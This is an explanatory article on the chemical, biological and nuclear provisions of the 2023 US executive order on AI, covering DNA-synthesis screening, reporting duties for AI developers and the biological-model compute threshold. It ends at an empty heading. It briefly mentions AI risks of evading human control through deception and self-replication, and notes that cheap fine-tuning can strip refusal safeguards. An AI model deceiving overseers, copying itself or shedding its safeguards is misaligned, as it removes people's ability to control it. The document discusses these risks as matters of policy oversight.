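# Chemical, biological and nuclear provisions of the 2023 US executive order on AI

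## What existed before the order: AI models, made-to-order DNA and presidential powers

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was a directive on artificial intelligence that covered subjects from consumer protection to immigration. A few of its provisions told federal agencies to measure and reduce the risk that AI helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These provisions concerned AI developers, companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and the government laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear arsenal. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but some of the work continued. A national policy of 5 November 2026 replaced the order's best-known product, a set of screening rules for DNA sellers.

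Much of what the order asked for already existed in voluntary form. DNA companies had been checking customers' orders for two decades, the health department had published advice on how to do so, and the largest AI companies had promised to test their models for weapons risks.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the people who work for him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. They carry the force of law only when the president draws on his own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him, according to *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress (Richards, 2021).

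In practice this gives a president a lot of power over federal agencies but little over everybody else. He can tell the Energy Department to build a test for AI models, but his order alone does not oblige a private company to submit a model to it. To influence companies, he needs either a statute that already lets the government make demands of businesses or federal money. An agency that funds research can attach conditions to its grants, and those conditions then affect the firms that grant holders buy from. An order cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, however, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out. The 2023 order used both routes, a statute for the AI developers and grant conditions for the DNA sellers.

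The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, gives the president broad authority to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses Section 705 of the act to survey industry. The companies it selects must answer, but the section does not let the government forbid a product.

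A president can revoke an earlier president's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush undid Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama undid Bush's in 2009. A final regulation is harder to undo, because an agency normally has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw it.

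### Two kinds of AI model

Two kinds of AI model worried biosecurity specialists in 2023, for different reasons. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary words. Biological design tools learn mainly from biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. They predict what a molecule will look like or do, and some propose new molecules. Anyone can ask a language model a question, but using a design tool and judging its results usually takes a specialist.

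In a June 2023 paper, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that language models would make known weapons methods accessible to more people, and that design tools could increase the worst harm that people who already had the skills might do.

The evidence on language models was thin, and part of it came from the developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside experts to explore whether the model could help someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself, but that it could save such a person time by finding information that is hard to find with ordinary search tools. Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested candidate pandemic pathogens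 and named DNA companies that were unlikely to check orders. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine and involved no laboratory work, so it showed what chatbots would discuss in 2023 but provided little evidence of what a novice could have done with the information. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more worried about future models than current ones. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk of AI systems filling in the missing steps of a biological attack within two or three years.

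The best-known demonstration of how design tools could be misused involved chemicals. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that they had used one of their drug-discovery models to design toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them, which would have been harder than designing them.

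That gap between design and object is the main reason for doubt about both families. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), an article by people who run biosafety compliance at research institutions, accepts that AI may ease some of the planning, but adds that turning a computer design into a working organism still takes a well-equipped laboratory, hands-on knowledge and repeated trial and error. The gap is also a point where governments can intervene, because a biological design does nothing until somebody turns it into a molecule, and that step often goes through a company that sells DNA.

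### How companies sell DNA, and what they check

Researchers usually order the DNA they need from a provider, a company that makes synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA made to order from a written sequence). They upload the sequence to the provider's website and receive the molecule by courier. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit. Some laboratories instead make DNA in house with their own machine, called a benchtop synthesizer.

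The security problem became public in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry and the government responded. Two kinds of check emerged, sequence screening and customer screening. Sequence screening compares the ordered DNA sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Customer screening establishes who is buying and whether that person has a legitimate use for the product.

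DNA companies did not routinely screen orders at first. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. He found that many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all. Over the next three years the companies argued about how much screening they could afford. A group of German firms wanted a human expert to look at every suspicious match. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a cheaper automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics thought the list was weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months.

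In November 2009 the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a stricter common protocol. According to its own announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five held about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Members agreed to screen the complete sequence of every gene order, and the proteins it could encode, against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database. They also agreed to verify customers, keep records for eight years and obey the relevant law, and they reserved the right to refuse any order and notify the authorities. A 2017 version of the protocol tightened the customer rule, limiting DNA from regulated pathogens to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial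 laboratories.

According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, one purpose of a common protocol was to stop buyers from shopping around for a provider that did not screen. The consortium could prevent this only among its own members, which numbered 23 by 2022. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a company has to demonstrate its screening to join, but that nobody retests it afterwards.

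### The health department's guidance of 2010 and 2023

The US government issued its own voluntary guidance in October 2010, through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, no national government had published such guidance before. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* recommends that providers check both the customer and the DNA sequence for each order, and they can do either first. To check the customer, the provider verifies who they are and looks for warning signs, such as evasiveness about an affiliation or no evident reason to buy DNA. If either check raises a concern, the provider should do follow-up screening, which means asking about the intended use and contacting someone like the buyer's biosafety officer or supervisor. If doubts remain, the provider should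 call the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office.

For the sequence check, HHS recommended a method it called "best match". The provider compares each stretch of 200 letters, and the protein fragments it could encode, with GenBank, the public database of known sequences. An order contains a sequence of concern if the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin and no harmless organism matches equally well. Pathogens share many ordinary genes with harmless microbes, so a cruder comparison would produce many false alarms. A hit is only a reason to ask questions, since vaccine and diagnostics researchers order such sequences for their work.

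"Regulated" here meant two existing lists: the select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the health and agriculture departments control inside the United States, and, for foreign orders, the Commerce Department's export-control list. Commenters had asked HHS for a database of dangerous sequences from other organisms. HHS declined because nobody could then compile one using objective criteria. A National Academies study that year had found it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Epstein and colleagues report that some in the industry thought the government's standard was lower than the one their companies already met.

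The guidance became outdated. In 2018 Canadian researchers published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which many virologists had considered infeasible. The White House science office began reviewing the guidance that year, but the review lapsed. HHS restarted it in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and issued the final revision on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed the AI order. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) is voluntary like its predecessor but much broader.

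| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Material to screen | Double-stranded DNA | All DNA and RNA |
| Length of the stretch that screening should catch | 200 letters | 200 letters at first, 50 within three years |
| Sequence of concern | Best match to a listed pathogen or toxin | The same, plus, as soon as practical, sequences from unlisted organisms that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
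| Whom HHS addressed | Providers | Providers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers, research institutions and individual users |
| Record-keeping | Eight years | At least three years, longer if the burden allows |

The minimum screening length has caused confusion. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the summary page from ASPR, the HHS office that wrote the guidance, lists only 50. The guidance keeps 200 as the minimum and recommends moving to 50 within three years, by October 2026. A shorter window catches smaller pieces of a dangerous gene but also produces more hits for people to review.

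The 2023 guidance also asked makers of benchtop synthesizers to build screening into the machines and to sell them only to verified customers. It briefly addressed newly designed proteins, the case in which AI design tools matter most. Best match compares an order with sequences already in a database, and a new protein may not resemble any of them. For these orders, HHS encouraged providers to develop software that predicts what a sequence does, and it acknowledged that a full database of harmful sequences might not exist yet.

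The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, reported in 2015 that most providers followed the voluntary 2010 guidance. But according to *Safety by design*, no government required screening in early 2023, so a company that skipped it saved money and broke no law. The saving grew over time because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of expert reviewers did not.

A federal advisory board proposed in 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant sellers. The Venter Institute made the same case in 2015, since federal grant holders and contractors bought so much of the DNA. California adopted a modest version for its state universities in 2022, and the 2023 order took the idea to the federal level. Skeptics argued that anyone able to build a pathogen from ordered DNA could probably obtain it some other way, and in 2025 *Why implementation gaps could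 undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* noted that there was still no documented malicious incident involving synthetic DNA.

### Why nuclear questions are different

No company sells plutonium or highly enriched uranium by mail order, as DNA providers sell DNA. Biologists publish most of what they learn, and a company with a few good virologists can judge whether a chatbot's answer about a virus is correct. But the Atomic Energy Act makes information on the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created. The Energy Department holds most of this information, chiefly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons.

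An AI company therefore cannot properly test its own model on this subject, because it has no lawful access to the right answers and an employee who found a dangerous answer might not recognize it. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, involve fewer secrets, but NNSA has much of the expertise because it also runs the programs that protect radioactive sources in hospitals and industry.

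### The company commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more joined in September. The commitments included having both staff and outsiders probe new models for harmful capabilities before release, a practice called red-teaming. The priority subjects for this testing included biological, chemical and radiological risks, in particular whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon. The list did not name nuclear weapons. The companies also promised to share information on risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against theft.

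These commitments covered only generative models more powerful than any on the market at the time, which left out nearly all biological design tools. Each company chose its own tests and its own threshold for a worrying result. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

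## What the order said, clause by clause, October 2023

Biden signed the order three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has thirteen sections and fills 36 pages. Most of it concerns subjects other than CBRN, such as visas, privacy and federal hiring. Almost all the CBRN provisions are in section 4, on safety and security, and depend on a definition in section 3.

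### Who had to act, and by when

Among these provisions, only section 4.2 put a legal duty on companies. It required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their largest models. Section 4.4(b)(iii) relied on federal money. Agencies that fund life-science research had to make grant holders buy synthetic DNA from providers that screen their orders, so a provider that did not screen could lose those customers. The remaining CBRN provisions required federal officials to produce a report, a guideline or a plan. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, lists the order as one that applies mainly to the government.

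Section 13 gave officials some leeway. It made every task subject to existing law and to the money Congress had appropriated, and it gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Section 12 created a White House AI Council to see that agencies did the work on time, so an agency that missed a deadline would have to explain the delay to the council rather than to a judge.

Most deadlines ran from the day of signing, but three ran from the completion of an earlier task. The White House science office (OSTP) released its DNA screening framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), so the two tasks that followed from it were due 180 days later, on 26 October. The third deadline was for agencies to review their data within 180 days of receiving review guidelines.

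| Section | Task | Who had to act | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Require reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | Commerce Department | 90 days | 28 January 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Sign a contract for a study of AI and biosecurity | Defense Department | 120 days | 27 February 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Evaluate how AI could help make CBRN threats, and report to the president | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
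| 4.4(b)(i) | Establish a screening framework for synthetic DNA and RNA | OSTP | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start work with industry on screening standards | NIST | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.1(a) | Issue guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks | NIST | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(b) | Develop a plan for AI testing tools and begin to carry it out | Energy Department | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
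| 4.7(a) | Write guidelines for security reviews of federal data | Chief Data Officer Council | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.8 | Submit a proposed national security memorandum | Two senior White House aides | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(iii) | Make screening a condition of research funding | Agencies that fund life-science research | 180 days after the framework | 26 October 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(iv)(A) | Develop a way to stress-test DNA screening | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework | 26 October 2024 |
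| 4.7(b) | Review federal data for security risks | All agencies | 180 days after the guidelines | 22 January 2025, if the guidelines came out on their last permitted day |

The last date in the table fell two days after Trump revoked the order.

Some of these deadlines applied only to starting the work. The Defense Department had to sign a contract for its study by 27 February, but the order set no date for the study itself. NIST had to begin its work with the DNA industry by 27 April. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast in June 2024 that the administration had met every deadline up to then. That is nearly true of the screening framework, which was due on a Saturday and came out the following Monday.

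### The definition of a dangerous model: section 3(k)

The order focused most on what it called "dual-use foundation models". Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and be useful in many settings. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify to perform well at them.

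The order lists three examples of such tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other two are powerful automated hacking and evading human control through deception. Because these are only examples, a model could meet the definition in some other way.

The CBRN example concerns novices, so it fits the worry about chatbots better than the one about biological design tools. Most design tools would also not meet the rest of the definition, since their developers train them on narrow data for a narrow purpose.

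A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against misuse. The definition doesn't explain why, but section 4.6, which ordered a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, lists the removal of safeguards as one of the security risks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the risk in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, he wrote, but modifying a finished one often costs a few hundred, which can be enough to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Exempting models with safeguards would therefore have exempted models that were easy to make dangerous. Scharre also called all three example risks somewhat speculative, although he thought the early abilities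 of the best models suggested that later ones could pose them.

### Guidance from NIST and tools from the Energy Department: section 4.1

Section 4.1(a) told NIST to write guidelines to help developers red-team their models, especially dual-use foundation models. NIST also had to start an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for measuring capabilities that could cause harm. The section named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. The guidelines were meant to promote consensus industry standards, so a company could ignore them without penalty.

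The guidelines mattered because section 4.2 used them to determine what companies had to report. Buchanan said that they would cover the tests a company should run to ensure its system does not increase the risk of biological weapons, and that the government would then base its mandatory questions on them. The work went to the new AI Safety Institute inside NIST, although section 4.1 does not mention the institute.

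Section 4.1(b) told the Energy Department to plan, and as far as the law and its budget allowed to build, tools for testing AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether a model could produce outputs that represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The list omits radiological weapons, although the department has expertise on them.

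The tools had to be able to assess near-term extrapolations of what AI could do, so that the next generation of models would not make them obsolete. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks, and it could do the work only to guard against them. That restriction makes sense because the department designs nuclear weapons and would now be studying how AI might help others design them.

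Section 4.1(b) required the department to consult private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators "as appropriate". It did not require companies to hand over models for testing, so the department would need a company's agreement to access its model.

### What companies had to report: section 4.2

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that was mandatory for private AI developers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability" of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense. That phrase ties the reporting rule to the Defense Production Act.

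Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and its total computing power.

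Commerce was to decide which models and clusters were large enough to fall under the rule. Until it did, the rule applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it primarily on biological sequence data. According to Scharre, administration officials said they had set the general threshold to cover future models, not existing ones. Scharre estimated from leaked information that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order does not define "biological sequence data" or specify how much of it makes a model "primarily" biological. It also does not explain how a model trained mostly on DNA or protein sequences could meet a definition that requires broad data.

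The rules on red-team results came in two stages. Once NIST had issued its guidelines, companies would report how their models performed in tests based on them. Before then, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) listed four subjects on which companies had to report the results of any tests they had run:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
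- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not on this list, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers all of them. A company that tested a model's knowledge of nerve agents in early 2024 had no specific duty under this clause to report the results. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 were broader, since they made chemical and radiological risks priorities for testing as well. Even after NIST issued its guidelines, companies would have to report chemical or nuclear results only if NIST chose to include those subjects.

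The clause on biological results concerned non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, so it did not cover help that a model might give to a government's weapons program. It also applied to "any" testing the company had conducted, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

Section 4.2 required companies to provide information, but the administration described it in stronger terms than the text supports. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, promised that the measures would ensure AI systems were safe "before companies make them public". Buchanan said the Defense Production Act held companies accountable for doing the safety tests. Scharre noted that companies did not need the government's approval to release a model, and that the order did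 not specify what would happen if officials judged a company's safety measures inadequate. Buchanan acknowledged the first limit, saying the order "doesn't limit what they can develop".

The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. It relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and concerned cyberattacks rather than CBRN weapons.

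### Two assessments of the risk: section 4.4(a)

Section 4.4 is the only part of the order with CBRN threats in its title. It begins by ordering two studies, which suggests the drafters thought the government did not yet know how large the risk was.

The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats and how AI could help counter them. It had to consult specialists from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and independent testing organizations. Its report to the president had to assess which types of AI model might present CBRN risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, deployment, publication or use, including requirements for safety evaluations. This request for recommendations is the closest the CBRN provisions come to restricting models.

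The other study was about biology alone. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, to examine:

- how AI can increase biosecurity risks, in particular generative models trained on biological data, and how to reduce those risks;
- the national security implications of using government-held biological data to train such models, especially data on pathogens;
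- how AI can reduce biosecurity risks;
- any other concerns or opportunities involving AI and synthetic biology that the Secretary of Defense chose to add.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a guide from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that existing rules on dangerous pathogen research did not adequately define what makes a risk concerning. For both studies, it was therefore unclear what standard the experts would use to compare the danger with and without AI. CSET also asked whether Homeland Security would consult life scientists as well as weapons specialists, and whether the benefits of open biological data for medical research would be considered.

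### DNA screening: section 4.4(b)

Section 4.4(b) divided the work on DNA screening among four sets of agencies. OSTP had to write a framework to "encourage" providers to adopt comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening, and could draw on existing guidance such as the revised HHS advice. The framework had to set criteria for continually identifying sequences that could threaten national security. It also had to set standard methods for screening orders and customers, checking how well that screening works, and reporting suspicious activity to the authorities.

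The order's demand for verification was its main addition to HHS's existing recommendations, and it went further than the industry consortium's single check of members when they joined.

NIST had to work with industry on the technical details, "for possible use" by providers. These details included specifications for effective screening, advice on managing and securing databases of sequences of concern, implementation guides, and ways to test or certify that a provider meets a standard (conformity assessment). NIST was supposed to base this work on OSTP's framework, but the two tasks had the same deadline. CSET asked how industry's views could influence a framework that OSTP would be finishing just as NIST began its consultation.

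Within 180 days of the framework being established, every agency that funds life-science research had to require, as a condition of funding, that grant holders buy synthetic nucleic acids from providers or manufacturers that adhere to the framework. The only proof the clause mentions is the provider's own attestation that it complies. The order did not say whether the condition covered DNA that a grant-holding laboratory bought with other money, and the words "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" left each agency some discretion.

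CSET welcomed the provision and estimated that it would capture most biological research but miss a malicious person without federal funding. It argued that covering every buyer would require an act of Congress. It also asked whether the framework would apply to benchtop synthesizers, which section 4.4(b) does not mention. OSTP later included them in the framework.

The order told the Department of Homeland Security to develop a method for evaluating and stress-testing providers' screening systems, then send an annual report with recommendations to the national security adviser, OSTP and the White House pandemic office. The order did not require providers to take part in the tests.

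### Federal data and the national security memorandum: sections 4.7 and 4.8

Section 4.7 dealt with data the government publishes. CSET points out that the government owns, partly funds or contributes to some of the largest collections of DNA sequences, protein structures and chemical properties, which developers can use to train biological models. A 2019 law, the OPEN Government Data Act, promotes the release of government data in machine-readable form. The order kept that goal but noted that a dataset harmless on its own could become a risk when combined with others.

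The Chief Data Officer Council had to write guidelines for identifying federal data whose release could aid the development of CBRN weapons or autonomous hacking tools. Each agency then had to review every dataset in its official inventory, but it had to address only the highest-priority CBRN risks, including the ways the data could be used to train AI. The order did not specify how agencies should address those risks, for example by withholding a dataset or restricting access to it.

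Section 4.8 required the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, to submit a draft of a separate national security memorandum on AI to the president within 270 days. The memorandum was to cover AI in military and intelligence systems, which the NIST guidelines left out, and to order action against the threatening use of AI by foreign adversaries. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* says the order left the national security questions for fuller treatment in the memorandum because they were complex. Section 4.8 does not mention CBRN weapons, but the memorandum Biden issued in October 2024, three months after the draft was due, does cover them.

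### Why biology got the most attention

More of these provisions mention biological weapons than any other kind, and section 4.4(a) gives them "a particular focus". The order explains this briefly in section 4.4(b), which states that AI's capabilities could substantially increase the risk that people misuse synthetic nucleic acids. The White House fact sheet is more cautious. It refers to the danger of using AI to engineer harmful biological materials and to risks "potentially made worse by AI". Neither document cites evidence or compares biology with chemistry or nuclear physics.

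Buchanan, who worked on the order, discussed it in a CBS News interview after leaving government. According to AlterNet's report of the interview, he said the order had a "long section on bio" because the Biden administration had been very alert to AI's abilities in biology. He saw both the good AI could do for medical discovery and a legitimate concern about misuse. The order reflects both, as it directed Homeland Security and the National Academies to study how AI could reduce the danger as well as add to it.

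Reed, who led the creation of the order, agreed that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons, but said "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". The quote comes from *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from the week of the signing. The profile also describes a cabinet meeting that summer at which members tried out ChatGPT and somebody asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do.

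## The reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2(b) of the order set interim reporting thresholds of 10^26 training operations for any model and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data". These were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

The order does not explain why its threshold for biological models is lower than the 10^26 operations it sets for other models, but the size of biological models in 2023 may be the reason. The largest publicly known one took about as much computing to train as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, according to *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an early-2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. A single threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered no publicly known biological model.

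### Counting the operations

A model learns by reading its training data in small pieces called tokens. In a protein model a token is usually one amino acid, and in a DNA model it is usually one letter of the sequence. For every token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice that much work to find out how each parameter should change. That adds up to six operations per parameter per token, which gives a simple estimate:

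training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10^10 operations per token, so the model reaches 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers normally use for training. A hundred H100s running at an average of 40 percent of full speed would reach 10^23 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 80 years.

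Whether a model reaches the threshold can depend on what counts as one operation. Chips can do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and counting the pair as one operation instead of two would halve the total. Under a proposed rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, the pair counts as two.

The formula works well for models built like language models, which include most of the largest biological ones. Many smaller tools have unusual designs that make their training compute harder to estimate. A later Epoch AI dataset of 361 biological models had compute figures for only 163.

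### Which models crossed the line

Soon after the order was issued, Epoch AI found one model above the biological threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. No American model was known to have exceeded it when Biden signed the order, although a drug company could have built one without publishing anything.

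The table lists the published figures for the best-known models alongside the result of the formula. Most of the parameter and token counts come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues), the paper that introduced a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research center in California.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Published figure | 6 × parameters × tokens | Compared with 10^23 |
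|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times the line |
| Evo 1 | 2024 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 | 1.26 × 10^22 | about an eighth of it |
| ESM3 (largest version) | June 2024 | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 11 times the line |
| Evo 2 7B | February 2025 | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | none | 9.4 × 10^22 | just under it |
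| Evo 2 40B | February 2025 | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times the line |
| EDEN (largest version) | January 2026 | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 times the line |

The xTrimoPGLM figure is also consistent with the hardware used. The developers ran 768 of Nvidia's older A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full speed those chips could have done about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies that they averaged a little under a fifth of their peak, which is low but plausible. The true total may be higher, since the developers wrote that July that training was still going on.

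The formula gives less than half of the published figure for ESM3. The announcement by its developer, EvolutionaryScale, gives a total of over 10^24 operations, which the company believed was more than anyone had yet used on a biological model. The most likely explanation is that the 771 billion tokens count each piece of data once, while training went over the data more than once. Both figures are well above the 10^23 threshold.

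Basecamp Research, the London company that developed EDEN, described the model as comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class models", but Paul Scharre estimated about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, ten times as many as for EDEN.

ESM3 was the only American model in the table above the threshold to be released while the order was in force. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty covered training that was under way or planned, so Evo 2's developer, the Arc Institute, may well have had to report it in 2024, if the duty applied to such a model.

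The thresholds stayed fixed while the computing used to train biological models grew. Epoch AI first estimated that it had grown eight- to tenfold a year for six years, a pace that would have taken many developers past the threshold by 2025. It later looked only at the largest models and found a slowdown. For protein language models, it estimated growth of 3.7 times a year since about May 2021, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 6, and for more specialized protein tools, about 2.2 times a year. The estimate for protein language models is based on only 18 models. Still, EDEN in 2026 was no larger than Evo 2 had been a year earlier, which is consistent with slower growth.

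### Did the duty reach biological models at all?

The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) fell on developers of "potential dual-use foundation models", which by the order's definition had to have broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. Section 4.2(b) applied the duty to "any model" above either of two computing thresholds. The order could therefore be read as covering every model above a threshold, or only those that also met the definition.

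Read narrowly, the thresholds cover only the largest of the models that already meet the definition. Evo 2 7B would be too small to qualify even if its developers had trained it for longer, and so, arguably, would the 10-billion-parameter model in the example above. ESM3 and Evo 2 40B have enough parameters, but it is doubtful that a collection of proteins or genomes counts as "broad data", however many species it covers. Few models trained mainly on biological sequences could pass that test, so this reading leaves the 10^23 clause with almost no effect, and lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless.

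On a broad reading, crossing a threshold was enough to require reporting until Commerce set its own conditions. The phrase "any model" supports this, as does the word "potential" in section 4.2(a). Epoch AI interpreted the order this way, writing that biological models above 10^23 operations would face mandatory disclosures. The drafters probably meant this too, but a company still had a reasonable argument for not reporting, which they could have ruled out by adding one sentence to the definition.

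The word "primarily" caused a separate problem. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model from 2022, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large databases of proteins and genes. Most of its training data was text, however, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI estimated how much biological data a general model could use without meeting either threshold. The public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion tokens at 200 amino acids each. A general model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its data could therefore include every known protein sequence and still be only 14 percent biological, so it would fall under neither threshold. Yet training on the protein sequences alone would use about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than EvolutionaryScale used for all of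 ESM3.

The order also gives no way to decide whether a protein's three-dimensional structure counts as "sequence data". ESM3's developer trained it on the structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences, and added hundreds of millions of computer-predicted examples.

The lower threshold did not cover chemical weapons. The drug-discovery model that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used to generate toxic molecules in 2022 worked with small chemical compounds, which have no DNA or protein sequence. The developer of such a tool would have had to report it to the government only if it reached 10^26 operations.

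### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

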